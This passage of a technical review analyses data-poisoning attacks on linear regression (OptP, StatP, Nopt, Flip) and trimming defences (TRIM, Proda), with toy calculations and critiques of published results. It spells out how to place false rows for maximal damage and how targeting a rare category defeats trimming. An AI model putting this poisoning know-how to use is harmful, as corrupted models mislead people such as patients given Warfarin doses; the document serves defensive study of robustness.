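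The toy data show why the starting point matters. Suppose the attacker copies 25 clean rows spread evenly along the line and follows the gradient. Starting from InvFlip and moving only the features lowers the slope to about 0.78. Rows copied from roughly the left third drift to x = 0, where they have no leverage, and the others reach x = 1 but keep responses well above 0. Starting from BFlip lowers the slope to about 0.73. Rows from the right half start at y = 0 and reach (1, 0), while rows from the left half start at y = 1 and drift to x = 0.

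Moving the response as well improves the InvFlip result to about 0.67. It barely changes the BFlip result, because most rows that start at y = 1 reach x = 0 before their responses have fallen far, and at x = 0 the gradient with respect to the response is zero. None of the four versions does as well as 25 copies of (1, 0), which achieve 0.571.

StatP generates poisoning points without gradient ascent. It draws them from a multivariate normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, then rounds each feature to 0 or 1. It then queries the model at each point and sets the response to whichever end of the range is further from the prediction. The attacker needs only estimates of the mean and covariance and the ability to query the model. Jagielski and colleagues describe the resulting points as similar in distribution to the training data, with the same mean and covariance,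 but this holds only before rounding, which triples the variance of x on the toy data.

### Computed rows against random rows

With n = 100 and α = 0.25, the attacker adds 25 rows, a poisoning rate of 20%. The fitted slope is w = (n/3 + Σx_p·y_p) / (n/3 + Σx_p²), where the sums cover the added rows. Copies of (1, 0) contribute 0 to the numerator and 25 to the denominator, so the slope is 33.3/58.3 = 0.571. Rows drawn uniformly from the unit square contribute 25/4 and 25/3 on average, which gives 39.6/41.7 = 0.95. The clean fit has no error, so the poison causes all of the test MSE, which is (1 − w)²/3.

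| 25 added rows | Slope | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random in the square | 0.950 | 0.00083 |
| Randomly chosen corners | 0.864 | 0.0062 |
| StatP | 0.727 | 0.0248 |
| All at (1, 0) | 0.571 | 0.0612 |

The computed rows produce about 73 times as much error as the uniformly random ones. Moving the rows from random positions to random corners multiplies the error by about 7, and choosing the right corner multiplies it by about 10 again. StatP achieves 40% of the maximum with no optimization. It places half its rows at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and the second half have no effect on a line through the origin.

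The figure of 73 uses the average slope under random poison. The slope varies between random draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.027, and this variation adds error. Averaging the test MSE over many draws gives about 0.0011, which lowers the ratio to just under 60. With more clean rows and the same α, the slope varies less and the ratio approaches 73.

The attacker also needs far fewer copies of (1, 0) than random rows. Two copies lower the slope more than 25 uniformly random rows do on average, and 12 copies push it below 0.75. The average slope never falls below 0.75 with random rows, however many the attacker adds.

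The ratio drops from 73 to about 19 if the learner also fits an intercept. Twenty-five random rows then lower the slope to 0.8 on average and produce a test MSE of 0.0033, four times as much as without an intercept. Twenty-five copies of (1, 0) produce 0.0625, hardly more than without one. StatP is almost as damaging as the copies of (1, 0), with a test MSE of 0.061, because its rows at (0, 1) now have leverage too. For undefended least squares on this small problem, computed poison therefore produces a test MSE between one and two orders of magnitude higher than random poison does.

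### The 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on three public data sets. One gives weekly doses of the anticoagulant Warfarin for 5,700 patients, with 167 features once each category has its own 0/1 column. Another gives the interest rates of 887,383 loans from the lending site Lending Club, with 89 features. The third gives the sale prices of 1,460 houses, with 275 features. They used 1,400 records from each and split them into training, validation and test sets of about 467 rows each. They scaled every variable to [0,1], varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of 4 points, and averaged the results over five runs. They later corrected a bug in their defence, but the detailed attack results did not change.

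At most, OptP raised the test MSE to 155.7 times that of the clean model. Other increases were smaller, about 60-fold for ridge regression on house prices and about 20-fold for LASSO on the Warfarin data at a poisoning rate of 20%. Multiples of the clean error are hard to compare between data sets, because the same shift in the fit gives a larger multiple where the clean data lie closer to a line. On the noise-free toy data, the clean error is zero, so any harmful row gives an infinite multiple. The loan data are far from linear, so the clean error is high, and all the attacks raised it by smaller multiples.

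The largest gain over the baseline was for LASSO on house prices. At a 20% poisoning rate, OptP reached a test MSE of 0.369, which is 6.83 times the 0.054 that BGD reached. The table shows the test MSE for different versions of the loop, and a dash means the study lists no result.

| Start | Moves | Objective | Houses, 12% | Houses, 20% | Loans, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvFlip (BGD) | Features | Training | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
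| BFlip | Features | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| InvFlip | Both | Training | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| BFlip | Both | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| InvFlip | Both | Validation | 0.369 | 0.369 | – |
| BFlip | Both | Validation | – | – | 0.0376 |

Predicting 0.5 for every house would give a lower MSE than 0.369. It would be at most 0.25, since all the prices lie between 0 and 1. The MSE is 0.369 at 12%, 16% and 20%, so rows beyond the first 12% had no measurable effect on it.

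Jagielski and colleagues conclude that moving the response contributes greatly to an attack's effectiveness. The table supports this only in part. With the training objective, moving the response made no difference on the house data from a BFlip start and slightly reduced the damage at 20% from an InvFlip start. The best attack on ridge regression for the loan data moved only the features. The error on the house data jumped by a factor of 7.09 when the attacker moved both the features and the response and also switched to the validation objective.

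A likely reason is that the house data have fewer than two training rows per feature. With so few rows, a model can fit the clean training data fairly well and still predict badly on new houses, so the training loss is a poor measure of the damage. An attacker who uses error on separate data can measure the damage directly. On the loan data, with about five rows per feature, the same switch raised the error by only 17.5%.

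### Where the simple attack wins

OptP usually did more damage than StatP, but StatP produced 11% more error for LASSO on the loan data, and the two attacks were about equal for ridge regression on the loan and Warfarin data. Jagielski and colleagues also checked their version of the baseline by rerunning the attacks on PDF malware data with 300 training files, where StatP beat both BGD and OptP by 40% for ridge regression. They suggest that ridge regression is most vulnerable to points in the corners of the allowed range, which StatP reaches immediately.

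In these exceptions, OptP's ascent had evidently stopped at a local peak, as it does on the toy data. StatP's points lie within the same range as OptP's, so StatP could not have beaten OptP on the objective OptP maximizes if OptP had found the true maximum. Differences between that objective and the test error might explain a small loss, but hardly one of 40%. The damage reported for OptP is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can do, and measuring how much more damage is possible requires methods that solve the bilevel problem globally.

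StatP is also much faster. On the house data, OptP took about 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 seconds for LASSO, while StatP took about a tenth of a second. On the loan data, OptP took 160 seconds for LASSO and StatP about a hundredth of a second. Neither running time would deter a serious attacker, but StatP's speed makes it a convenient first test of a defence.

### Attacking without the training set

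Jagielski and colleagues also computed poison from a substitute data set and added it to the real training set. The table shows the resulting test MSE divided by the test MSE from poison computed on the real training set. A value of 1 means the attack was equally damaging without access to the real training data.

| Data | OptP, ridge | OptP, LASSO | StatP, ridge | StatP, LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
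| Warfarin | 1.301 | 1.092 | 0.927 | 0.971 |
| Loans | 1.100 | 1.028 | 0.989 | 1.110 |
| Houses | 0.479 | 1.779 | 0.886 | 1.034 |

Eleven of the twelve values are above 0.88, and seven are above 1. The exception is OptP against ridge regression on house prices, which lost about half its effect. Poison computed without the training set should not do better than poison computed with it, so the values well above 1 probably reflect local peaks and noise from averaging only five runs.

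An attacker who works from a substitute sample is close to the oblivious adversary of Blanc and colleagues. These results suggest that, for general error in linear regression, seeing the actual training sample usually helps the attacker little on real data and not at all on the toy data. Deng and colleagues proved that LASSO feature selection can behave differently.

### What the poison did to Warfarin doses

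To show the practical harm, Jagielski and colleagues compared the Warfarin doses predicted by the clean and poisoned models at a 20% poisoning rate. They report quantiles of the percentage change in dose. The 25% quantile for LASSO is 93.49%, so three quarters of patients had a change of at least that size. Their summary instead describes this figure as an average change for 75% of patients.

| Share of patients | Change of at least, ridge | Change of at least, LASSO |
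|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

Under LASSO, one patient in ten had a change above 359%, although the study's text gives that figure as the maximum. The corresponding level for ridge regression is higher. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still 75%.

A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so a change of 139% means the model predicted about 2.4 times the original dose, unless it predicted a negative one. The median original dose was 30 mg a week. Many errors of this size would probably alarm a doctor who saw them, so the figures measure the model's error, not how many patients would be harmed.

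### The missing random baseline

The 2018 study compares OptP with the clean model, with StatP and with BGD, which is also an optimized attack, but never with purely random rows. The factor of 155.7 includes any damage that random rows would have done at the same rate, and the factor of 6.83 measures only how much one optimized attack improves on another, so neither is comparable to the toy ratio of 73.

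Biggio and colleagues did compare their attack with random corruption, though for a classifier. They trained linear SVMs on 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1, and added a single false image. The ascent began from a randomly chosen genuine image with its label flipped, so the starting error was that caused by one random label flip. In the runs they show, the error rose from between 2% and 5% at the start to between 15% and 20% at the end. The false image also came to look partly like the other digit. For instance, the bottom of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1.

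A flipped label on a genuine image may be a more damaging random error than a row of uniform noise, so this baseline is fairly demanding. But the runs are selected examples with very small training sets. When Biggio and colleagues added more images and averaged over repeated samples, the error grew steadily with the share of poison but varied widely from run to run.

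## TRIM, the trimmed-loss defence of 2018

Jagielski and colleagues proposed the TRIM defence in the same 2018 paper as OptP and StatP. It repeats the refit-and-trim step that statisticians had used for decades. In their tests, it removed almost all the damage done by OptP. They also proved an error bound that holds however the attacker chose the poison, but the bound is weaker than it appears.

### The objective and the algorithm

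The learner receives N = n + p rows. It knows that p of them are false but not which ones. TRIM looks for the coefficients θ and the set I of n rows that together give the lowest training loss:

minimize over θ and I: L(D_I, θ), where I contains exactly n rows

D_I is the data in the chosen rows, and L is the learner's usual loss, which is the mean squared error plus an optional ridge, LASSO or elastic net penalty. Without a penalty, the objective is least trimmed squares (LTS) with h = n.

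The algorithm draws n of the N rows at random and fits the model to them. It then selects the n rows, out of all N, with the smallest residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats both steps until the loss stops changing.

The loss cannot rise, for the same reason as in LTS, so the algorithm always stops. In the 2018 tests, it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

On average, the random starting subset contains the same share of false rows as the whole training set, so the first fit is about as badly poisoned as a model with no defence. TRIM therefore helps only if later rounds improve on that fit. The learner must also know p, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that TRIM's accuracy depends heavily on this value being correct.

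TRIM adds little to the statistics. FAST-LTS had already run the same loop from hundreds of starts, where TRIM uses one, and a version of LTS with a LASSO penalty dates from 2013. TRIM's new contribution was its setting, in which an attacker computes the false rows. Jagielski and colleagues used a penalized trimmed loss against this attacker, tested it on such rows, and tried to bound the worst-case damage.

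### An earlier defence for low-rank features

Three of the same researchers had used this loop a year earlier. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) first appeared in 2016 as *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. It studies data whose many features are all combinations of a few underlying ones, so the clean rows lie in a subspace of k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the number of features. The learner first finds this subspace and then runs the regression inside it. The attacker knows the clean data and the learning algorithm, and can add false rows that disrupt either step.

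For the first step, Liu and colleagues found exactly when the learner can succeed. Let M be the largest number of clean rows that fit into a subspace of only k − 1 dimensions. If the features have no noise and p + M < n, any n rows that span k dimensions or fewer reveal the true subspace. If p + M ≥ n, no algorithm can find it with probability above one half, because the attacker can add p false rows, all pointing in one new direction, to those M clean rows. Together they form a false subspace that contains at least n rows, as many as the true one. A similar condition covers features with noise.

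The second step minimizes the sum of the n smallest squared residuals. If the responses have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the stated bound on the expected squared gap between the learned and true predictions is

4σ² (1 + √(1/(1 − α)))² log h

with probability at least 1 − c/h² for some constant c. Both exact steps require a search through subsets of rows, which takes exponential time. The practical version replaces each search with the refit-and-trim loop, started from n random rows. TRIM drops the subspace step, trims on the original features and adds the penalty.

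In tests on synthetic data with 400 rows and k = 10, the subspace method identified every false row when there were 190 or fewer. An older method began to fail at 20 false rows. With 20 features and up to 200 false rows out of 400, the trimmed regression predicted nearly as well as OLS trained on only the clean rows. Under the threat model, the attacker knows the defence, but the false rows in the regression tests came from the gradient attack of Xiao and colleagues, which targets an undefended model.

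Liu and colleagues also tested the full method on web traffic from a large company, using 91 features to predict whether a domain was malicious. The accuracy of ridge regression fell sharply after about 4,000 false rows, while the trimmed method stayed almost perfect until more than 10,000. They describe these amounts as 22% and 55% of the training set. But they also require α to be below 1, which rules out a majority of false rows, so the percentages are probably relative to the 18,000 genuine rows. The poisoning rates would then be 18% and 36%.

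### Tests against OptP

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with four other defences on the Warfarin, loan and house-price data, with OptP as the attack. The table gives the average running times in seconds.

| Defence | Method | Houses | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Refits to the n best-fitting rows | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RANSAC | Fits random subsets until one leaves few enough outliers | 0.33 | 0.30 |
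| Huber | Counts large residuals linearly, not squared | 7.86 | 0.37 |
| Chen | Selects features with an outlier-resistant dot product | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| RONI | Drops a row if training on it worsens validation error | 15.69 | 14.80 |

For ridge regression on house prices, where OptP raised the test MSE 60-fold, RANSAC reduced the error to 4.7 times that of the clean model. RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), a defence from work on spam filters, raised the error 18% above that of the undefended model. Huber regression raised it to 3.28 times that of the undefended model, or almost 200 times the clean error. Chen's method assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance, which none of these data sets has, and its error reached 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

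TRIM's test MSE was never more than 1% above the clean model's, for ridge or LASSO on any of the data sets. For LASSO on house prices it was 6.4% below, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some unusual but genuine houses. In the most extreme cases TRIM's error was lower than Huber's by a factor of 1,295, RANSAC's by 75 and RONI's by 71. These factors mostly reflect how badly the other methods failed. For example, the attack increased the error 60-fold and RONI raised it a further 18%, which together account for the factor of 71. All these results were published before the bug in the defence was corrected, so the exact factors may not hold.

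Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failures to their attacks producing inliers, points distributed like the genuine data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TRIM finds false rows by their large residuals and would have kept any poison that lay close to the clean fit. Leverage explains the results better. OptP's rows pull the fit towards themselves, which is the masking that Rousseeuw had shown, and Huber's loss does not prevent it. RONI tests one row at a time, and a single row among a hundred similar ones has little effect.

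The comparison was fair to the extent that RANSAC also used the true number of false rows, and Huber and RANSAC each received the best of five settings. But OptP computed its rows against a learner with no defence. The tests therefore show that TRIM removes poison designed for ordinary regression, but not what an attacker who plans for TRIM could do.

### The error bound and its proof

The theorem in the 2018 paper is meant to cover such an attacker. Let θ* be the model fitted to the n clean rows, and let θ̂ be the global optimum of TRIM's objective on the poisoned data. For any α below 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean rows for which

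MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L(D_clean, θ*) / (1 − α)

The proof takes three steps.

1. The n clean rows, paired with θ*, are one of the choices available to TRIM. The global optimum does at least as well, so its loss on the n rows it keeps is at most L(D_clean, θ*).
2. At most αn of the kept rows are false, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. Let D′ be any (1 − α)n of these.
3. Squared residuals and penalties cannot be negative. The sum of squared residuals over D′ is therefore no more than the sum over all the kept rows, which is at most n·L(D_clean, θ*). Dividing by (1 − α)n gives the bound.

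The proof is correct and makes no assumptions about the data or the attack. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that TRIM's error is at most 1.25 times the clean error when α is at most 20%. Their experiments went up to a poisoning *rate* of 20%, which corresponds to α = 25% and a bound of 1.33 times the clean error.

The larger problem is that the bound limits the error only on D′, which consists of clean rows that the trimmed fit kept. To extend the bound to new cases, Jagielski and colleagues argue that when α is small, the error on D′ must be close to the error on all the clean data, whichever rows D′ contains. That would be true if D′ were a random sample, but it need not be true of rows selected because they fit well.

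### A feature too rare to protect

Suppose the clean data are 1,000 houses, 50 of which have a lake view. On the scale from 0 to 1, prices average 0.2 without the view and 0.8 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average. A regression on this one binary feature should learn an intercept of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.6. An attacker adds 60 false houses with a lake view and a price of 0, so α = 0.06 and TRIM discards 60 rows.

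| | True fit | False fit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted price with a lake view | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rows discarded | The 60 false houses | All 50 real lake-view houses and the 10 worst-fitting others |
| Sum of squared residuals on kept rows | 10.0 | about 8.7 |

The false fit has the lower loss, so it is the global optimum. The false houses agree exactly, so they add nothing to the loss, while the ordinary variation among the real lake-view houses does add to it. Even 50 false houses would be enough, by a narrow margin. The attacker could have set the coefficient to a different value by choosing any other price in the allowed range.

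The theorem still holds, because D′ consists of 940 houses without a view, and the mean squared error on them is about 0.009, below the bound of 0.0106. On real lake-view houses the mean squared error is 0.65, 65 times the clean error. Over all houses it is 0.042, about four times the clean error, although the theorem seemed to limit the increase to 6%. With no defence, the same 60 rows would have pulled the predicted price of a lake-view house down to 0.36 and produced an overall error of about 0.02. TRIM roughly doubles this error because it discards every genuine row that contradicts the false ones.

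The algorithm also reaches this fit from a typical random start. The predicted price with a lake view begins at about 0.36, which is slightly closer to the false rows than to most of the real ones, so the first trim removes more real lake-view houses than false ones. The prediction falls to about 0.16 after one refit and to 0 after two.

No other way of trimming would solve this problem. Of the 110 houses with a lake view, 60 support one price and 50 support another, and nothing in the data marks the larger group as false. The condition that Liu and colleagues derived for the subspace step covers this case. With the intercept counted as a column, the clean rows span two dimensions, but the 950 houses without a view span only one. Recovery is impossible because 950 + 60 exceeds 1,000, the number of clean rows. Their bound for the regression step needs a similar condition, because its proof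 also treats the clean rows that survive trimming as a random sample.

A defender could check in advance which features are exposed. A coefficient is at risk when the attacker can add at least as many rows as there are clean rows that carry information about it. Real data sets contain many such features because each category becomes a 0/1 column. In the house data, this encoding turned 81 variables into 275. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the attacker adds about 19 rows to the 467 clean ones, enough to outnumber any category with fewer than 19 houses. Attacking a rare category adds little to the average test error, so it would hardly show in the measure used in the 2018 experiments.

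Experiments with classifiers provide evidence of this weakness. The attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) target one group of cases and are meant to leave accuracy on the others unchanged. In an illustration with logistic regression, the clean data formed three groups of 20 points, and 30 false points targeted one group. TRIM was given the exact number of false points but discarded the targeted group's genuine points instead of the false ones, which made the attack more effective.

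Their results on real data were mixed. On a data set of face images, with an attack twice the size of the target group, TRIM cut the loss of accuracy in the worst-hit group from 48 percentage points to zero. In another group the loss rose slightly, from 24 points to 26. On film reviews, TRIM gave no benefit with one version of the model and a reduction of about 8% with another. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues also proved that no learner can reliably resist such attacks if it decides each group's label from that group's training data alone. The theorem does not apply directly to linear regression, which shares information between groups through common coefficients. But a coefficient that only one group informs, such as the one for a lake view, behaves much like a label decided from that group's data alone.

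*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in a benchmark of census records differ widely in how easily an attacker can harm them. On synthetic data whose classes overlapped, nearly all groups were vulnerable.

### When the algorithm misses the optimum

The theorem also concerns the global optimum, which TRIM may not find. The toy data show how large the gap can be. If αn copies of (1, 0) are added to n clean points on y = x, with n large, the true line remains the global optimum for every α below 1, a poisoning rate of up to 50%, because fewer than n false rows cannot match its zero loss.

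TRIM starts from n random rows. When n is large, a fraction α/(1 + α) of them are false, so the first fit has the same slope as OLS on all the data, w₀ = 1/(1 + 3α).

At slope w, a clean row at x has an absolute residual of (1 − w)x, and every false row has an absolute residual of w. The two are equal at x = t, where

t = w/(1 − w)

Clean rows fit better than the false rows if they lie to the left of t and worse if they lie to the right. If t is at least 1, every clean row fits better, so TRIM keeps exactly the clean rows and the next slope is 1. If t is below 1, TRIM keeps the tn clean rows to the left of t and fills the other (1 − t)n places with false rows, if there are enough of them.

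The kept clean rows contribute nt³/3 to Σx² and to Σxy. The false rows contribute (1 − t)n to Σx² and nothing to Σxy. After refitting, the slope and the new value of t are

w′ = (t³/3) / (t³/3 + 1 − t) and t′ = t³ / (3(1 − t))

The ratio t′/t equals t²/(3(1 − t)), which increases with t. It is exactly 1 when t² + 3t − 3 = 0, and the positive solution is

c = (√21 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.791

If t starts above c, it grows at every round until it passes 1 and TRIM recovers the true slope. If t starts below c, it shrinks at every round. The starting value is w₀/(1 − w₀) = 1/(3α), so TRIM recovers when

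α < 1/(3c) ≈ 0.421

which is a poisoning rate of 29.6%. Above this threshold, t keeps falling until TRIM has kept every false row and only the (1 − α)n leftmost clean rows. The slope then settles at (1 − α)³ / ((1 − α)³ + 3α).

| α | Starting slope | 1 refit | 2 refits | 3 refits | 4 refits | Final test MSE | Test MSE of OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.536 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.099 |
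| 0.42 | 0.442 | 0.447 | 0.477 | 0.742 | 1 | 0 | 0.104 |
| 0.43 | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.262 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.255 | 0.106 |

Between α = 0.42 and α = 0.43, TRIM goes from a perfect fit to an error more than twice that of plain OLS. The threshold is the same whatever response the attacker gives the false rows at x = 1. Moving that response closer to the true line shrinks every residual by the same factor, so TRIM keeps the same rows. A response of 0 does the most damage once the capture succeeds.

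The false solution does not exist when α is below 1 − c ≈ 0.209, a poisoning rate of 17.3%, so even a start with slope 0 leads back to the true line. At 20%, the highest rate in the 2018 experiments, the false solution exists, but TRIM does not reach it from the random start because it recovers after a single trim whenever α is at most 1/3. TRIM's good results up to 20% are therefore consistent with a sudden failure at higher rates, which the experiments did not cover.

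Hawkins and Olive (2002), in *Inconsistency of resampling algorithms for high-breakdown regression estimators and a new algorithm*, had warned that the approximate algorithms used in practice generally tolerate less corruption than the exact estimators they approximate, and that the difference grows with the sample size. On the toy data, the exact estimator tolerates any corruption rate below 50%, while TRIM tolerates 29.6%.

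### Why tiny starts escape

Running TRIM again from another random set of n rows helps only when n is small, because the share of false rows in the starting set then varies enough to change the result. With 100 clean rows, by a normal approximation, about one start in three ends in capture if there are 40 false rows, and about one in ten avoids capture if there are 50. As n grows, the share becomes nearly the same in every random set, so all starts lead to the same result, and above the threshold even a thousand restarts would fail.

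FAST-LTS avoids this by starting from single rows. One clean row gives the true slope, and the first trim then removes all the poison. Even at α = 0.9, the chance that twenty starts all draw false rows is about 3 in 10 million. A start from a false row may still end at the false solution, but that solution has a positive trimmed loss, so a learner who keeps the run with the lowest loss will reject it.

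This remedy fails when the model has many coefficients. An unpenalized fit to the house prices needs to start from 276 rows, and at a poisoning rate of 20% the chance that all of them are clean is below 1 in 10²⁶. A penalty lets the learner start from fewer rows, but a model with 276 coefficients fitted to a handful of houses predicts poorly, so its residuals are a weak guide to which rows are false. Tiny starts would not have corrected the lake-view coefficient either, because the false fit is the global optimum in that case and a better search only finds it more reliably.

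## Stronger attacks and revised defences, 2020 to 2024

TRIM's good results in 2018 came from tests in which the learner knew exactly how many rows were false and the attacker designed the attack for an undefended learner. Research over the next few years kept the trimmed loss but changed the attack, how trimming starts and how the learner decides how many rows to discard. Other researchers asked whether a learner could limit the damage just by adjusting the ridge penalty.

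### An attack that counts its own rows

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, changed the quantity that the attacker maximizes. OptP maximizes the model's error on unpoisoned rows. Their attack, Nopt, also counts the residuals of the poisoning points placed so far. Its objective is

E = | L(D ∪ D_p) / L(D) − (n + p)/n |

where L is the sum of squared residuals. If the added rows resemble the clean ones, the sum grows in proportion to the number of rows and E is zero. Rows that scatter the data more widely make E larger. The search is the same gradient loop that OptP uses, and an attacker without the training set can run it on substitute data.

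Wen and colleagues compared Nopt with OptP at a poisoning rate of 20% on the three data sets from 2018 and a fourth data set of hourly bicycle rentals. Nopt gave the higher MSE in all sixteen combinations of data and model. The table shows Nopt's MSE divided by OptP's.

| Data | OLS | Ridge | LASSO | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Loans | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
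| Warfarin | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Bicycles | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

These ratios may not mean that Nopt harms predictions more, because an attack can raise training loss without harming predictions at all. Suppose the attacker adds 25 rows to the 100 clean ones in the toy data and the learner fits no intercept. Copies of (1, 0) produce a training loss of 14.3, summed over all 125 rows. Copies of (0, 1) produce a loss of 25, the most that any 25 rows in the unit square can produce, so an attacker who maximizes training loss would choose them. But a row at x = 0 has no leverage, so the slope stays at 1 and the test error stays at zero.

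With an intercept, the two goals nearly coincide. The training loss is highest when half the rows are at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0), which gives a test MSE of 0.061, compared with 0.0625 for 25 copies of (1, 0). Wen and colleagues' models include an intercept, so Nopt probably does real damage. It is harder to tell whether it does more than OptP. They attribute Nopt's lead to its effect on the final model's training-set MSE. If the MSE they report is measured on the training set, the comparison favours Nopt by construction, since Nopt maximizes that MSE and OptP does not.

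Their version of OptP also looks weak. It reached an MSE of 0.085 for LASSO on house prices, where Jagielski and colleagues had reported a test MSE of 0.369 at the same poisoning rate. Nopt reached 0.10. The paper also presents one set of undefended results twice, once as OLS, ridge and LASSO at a rate of 20% and once as LASSO at 4%, 12% and 20%, so at least one label is wrong. There is therefore little evidence that Nopt is a stronger attack than OptP at its best.

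Nopt did not defeat TRIM. In the LASSO tests, TRIM's MSE on the poisoned data was lower than the clean model's. Rows that scatter the data have large residuals, so TRIM discards them first.

But Wen and colleagues measured the MSE after each defence on the rows that the defence had kept. The optimum of the trimmed loss always fits its own rows at least as well as the clean model fits the clean rows, however poorly it predicts new cases. A defence that discarded every genuine lake-view house in the earlier example would therefore have passed this test.

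### Proda and the price of a clean group

Wen and colleagues' own defence, Proda, replaces TRIM's single large random start with many small ones:

1. Draw β random groups of γ rows each.
2. Fit a regression to each group.
3. For each fit, find the n rows with the smallest residuals out of all N, and refit to those.
4. Keep the refitted model with the lowest MSE on its own n rows.

Proda is close to FAST-LTS but uses fewer refit-and-trim steps, and it escapes bad starts on the toy data for the same reason FAST-LTS does. With 50 copies of (1, 0) added to 100 clean rows, Proda needs 11 groups of one row each to be almost certain of drawing at least one clean group.

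The number of groups comes from a short probability argument. Let ρ be the poisoning rate (Wen and colleagues write α for it). A randomly drawn row is clean with probability 1 − ρ, so a group of γ rows is entirely clean with probability of about (1 − ρ)^γ. The chance that every one of β groups contains a false row is

(1 − (1 − ρ)^γ)^β

To bring this chance down to a small ε, the learner needs

β ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − (1 − ρ)^γ)

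groups. For large groups this is roughly ln(1/ε) / (1 − ρ)^γ. Wen and colleagues set ε = 10⁻⁵, which gives the following counts.

| Rows per group | Rate of 4% | Rate of 12% | Rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 83 | 6,900 | 807,000 |
| 276 | 900,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

A group must have at least one row per coefficient, so the last line applies to the full house data, which has 275 features. Proda's running time is logarithmic in 1/ε, which Wen and colleagues describe simply as logarithmic, but it grows exponentially with the size of the group, and so with the number of features. They therefore tested the defence on only the first five house features, four loan features, three Warfarin features and eight bicycle features, with 300 clean rows. They found that the results became stable only when the group size γ approached the square of the number of features. For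 all 15 bicycle features, that would require about 7 × 10²² groups of 225 rows at a poisoning rate of 20%.

Their argument against TRIM is based on its worst-case running time. TRIM never returns to a set of rows it has left, so it can take no more rounds than there are sets of n rows, which for 300 clean rows and 75 false ones is more than 5⁸⁰. They did not construct data that would force TRIM anywhere near this upper limit, and the average they give corresponds to 21 rounds. They calculated the running times from iteration counts and an assumed speed, but the figures imply one iteration per millisecond, a million times slower than the speed they state. The ratios between the times are still informative. With groups of 50 rows at a rate of 20%, Proda needs about 38,000 times as many iterations as TRIM takes on average.

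Even when one of the draws is a clean group, Proda may not choose its fit, because it picks the fit with the lowest trimmed loss. Wen and colleagues argue that any false rows in the selected set must follow the pattern of the clean data and so can do little harm. The lake-view houses are a counterexample, because the false fit has a lower trimmed loss than the clean one and Proda would select it.

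In the reported experiments, Proda gave nearly identical results against OptP and Nopt. Both attacks place rows far from the clean fit, which makes them an easier test than poison that stays within ordinary noise. On the bicycle data, the MSE after Proda was about 10⁻¹⁹, while the clean model's was 0.015. An error that small means that the kept rows lie exactly on a plane, and is little evidence of how well the model would predict future rentals.

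Proda needs the poisoning rate as an input, and Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20% if the true rate is unknown. When they assumed 10% and the true rate was 20%, the MSE on the house data was 0.075, two and a half times the clean model's 0.030. On the Warfarin data it was 0.104, almost three times the clean 0.036. Assuming too high a rate seemed only to increase the running time. However, they measured error on the rows Proda kept. Discarding more rows usually lowers that error, so it doesn't show any loss of accuracy on new data.

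### Poisoning by flipping responses

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured that harm on separate test data. To make the attacker more realistic, they also assumed one who doesn't know what kind of model the learner uses, can't query it, and has only a smaller substitute data set from the same source.

Their attack, Flip, needs no gradients. The attacker calculates how far the response in each substitute row could move within the allowed range, and picks the rows where it could move furthest. The attacker then copies the features of those rows and sets each response to the opposite end of the range. For example, the attacker would copy the features of a patient on a very high dose and pair them with the lowest allowed dose.

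Flip resembles the boundary-flipping start that Jagielski and colleagues used for their gradient ascent, except that the attacker selects the rows with extreme responses instead of copying random ones. This selection increases the damage on the toy data without an intercept. With 25 randomly chosen rows and boundary-flipped responses, the slope falls to about 0.875 and the test MSE is 0.005. If the attacker instead picks the 25 most extreme rows from a substitute set of 100, the slope falls to about 0.77 and the test MSE is 0.018. StatP does somewhat more damage, with a test MSE of 0.025, and the maximum is 0.061.

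For flexible models such as neural networks, the order reverses, and Flip does more damage than StatP. StatP puts its rows in the corners of the feature range, where there are few genuine rows, so a flexible model can fit the false rows there and the genuine ones elsewhere. Adding 10% of StatP rows raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip's rows have the same features as genuine rows but conflicting response values, so no model can fit both.

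Müller and colleagues ran Flip on 26 data sets with at least 1,000 rows each, including the three from 2018. They set aside 25% of each data set as the attacker's substitute data, trained on 60% and tested on the remaining 15%. They used four linear models (ridge, LASSO, elastic net and Huber regression) and three nonlinear ones (a neural network, kernel ridge regression and a support vector regressor). They varied the poisoning ratio from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02. At a ratio of 0.04, the MSE of most models had doubled. Averaged over all seven models, Flip consistently did more damage than StatP.

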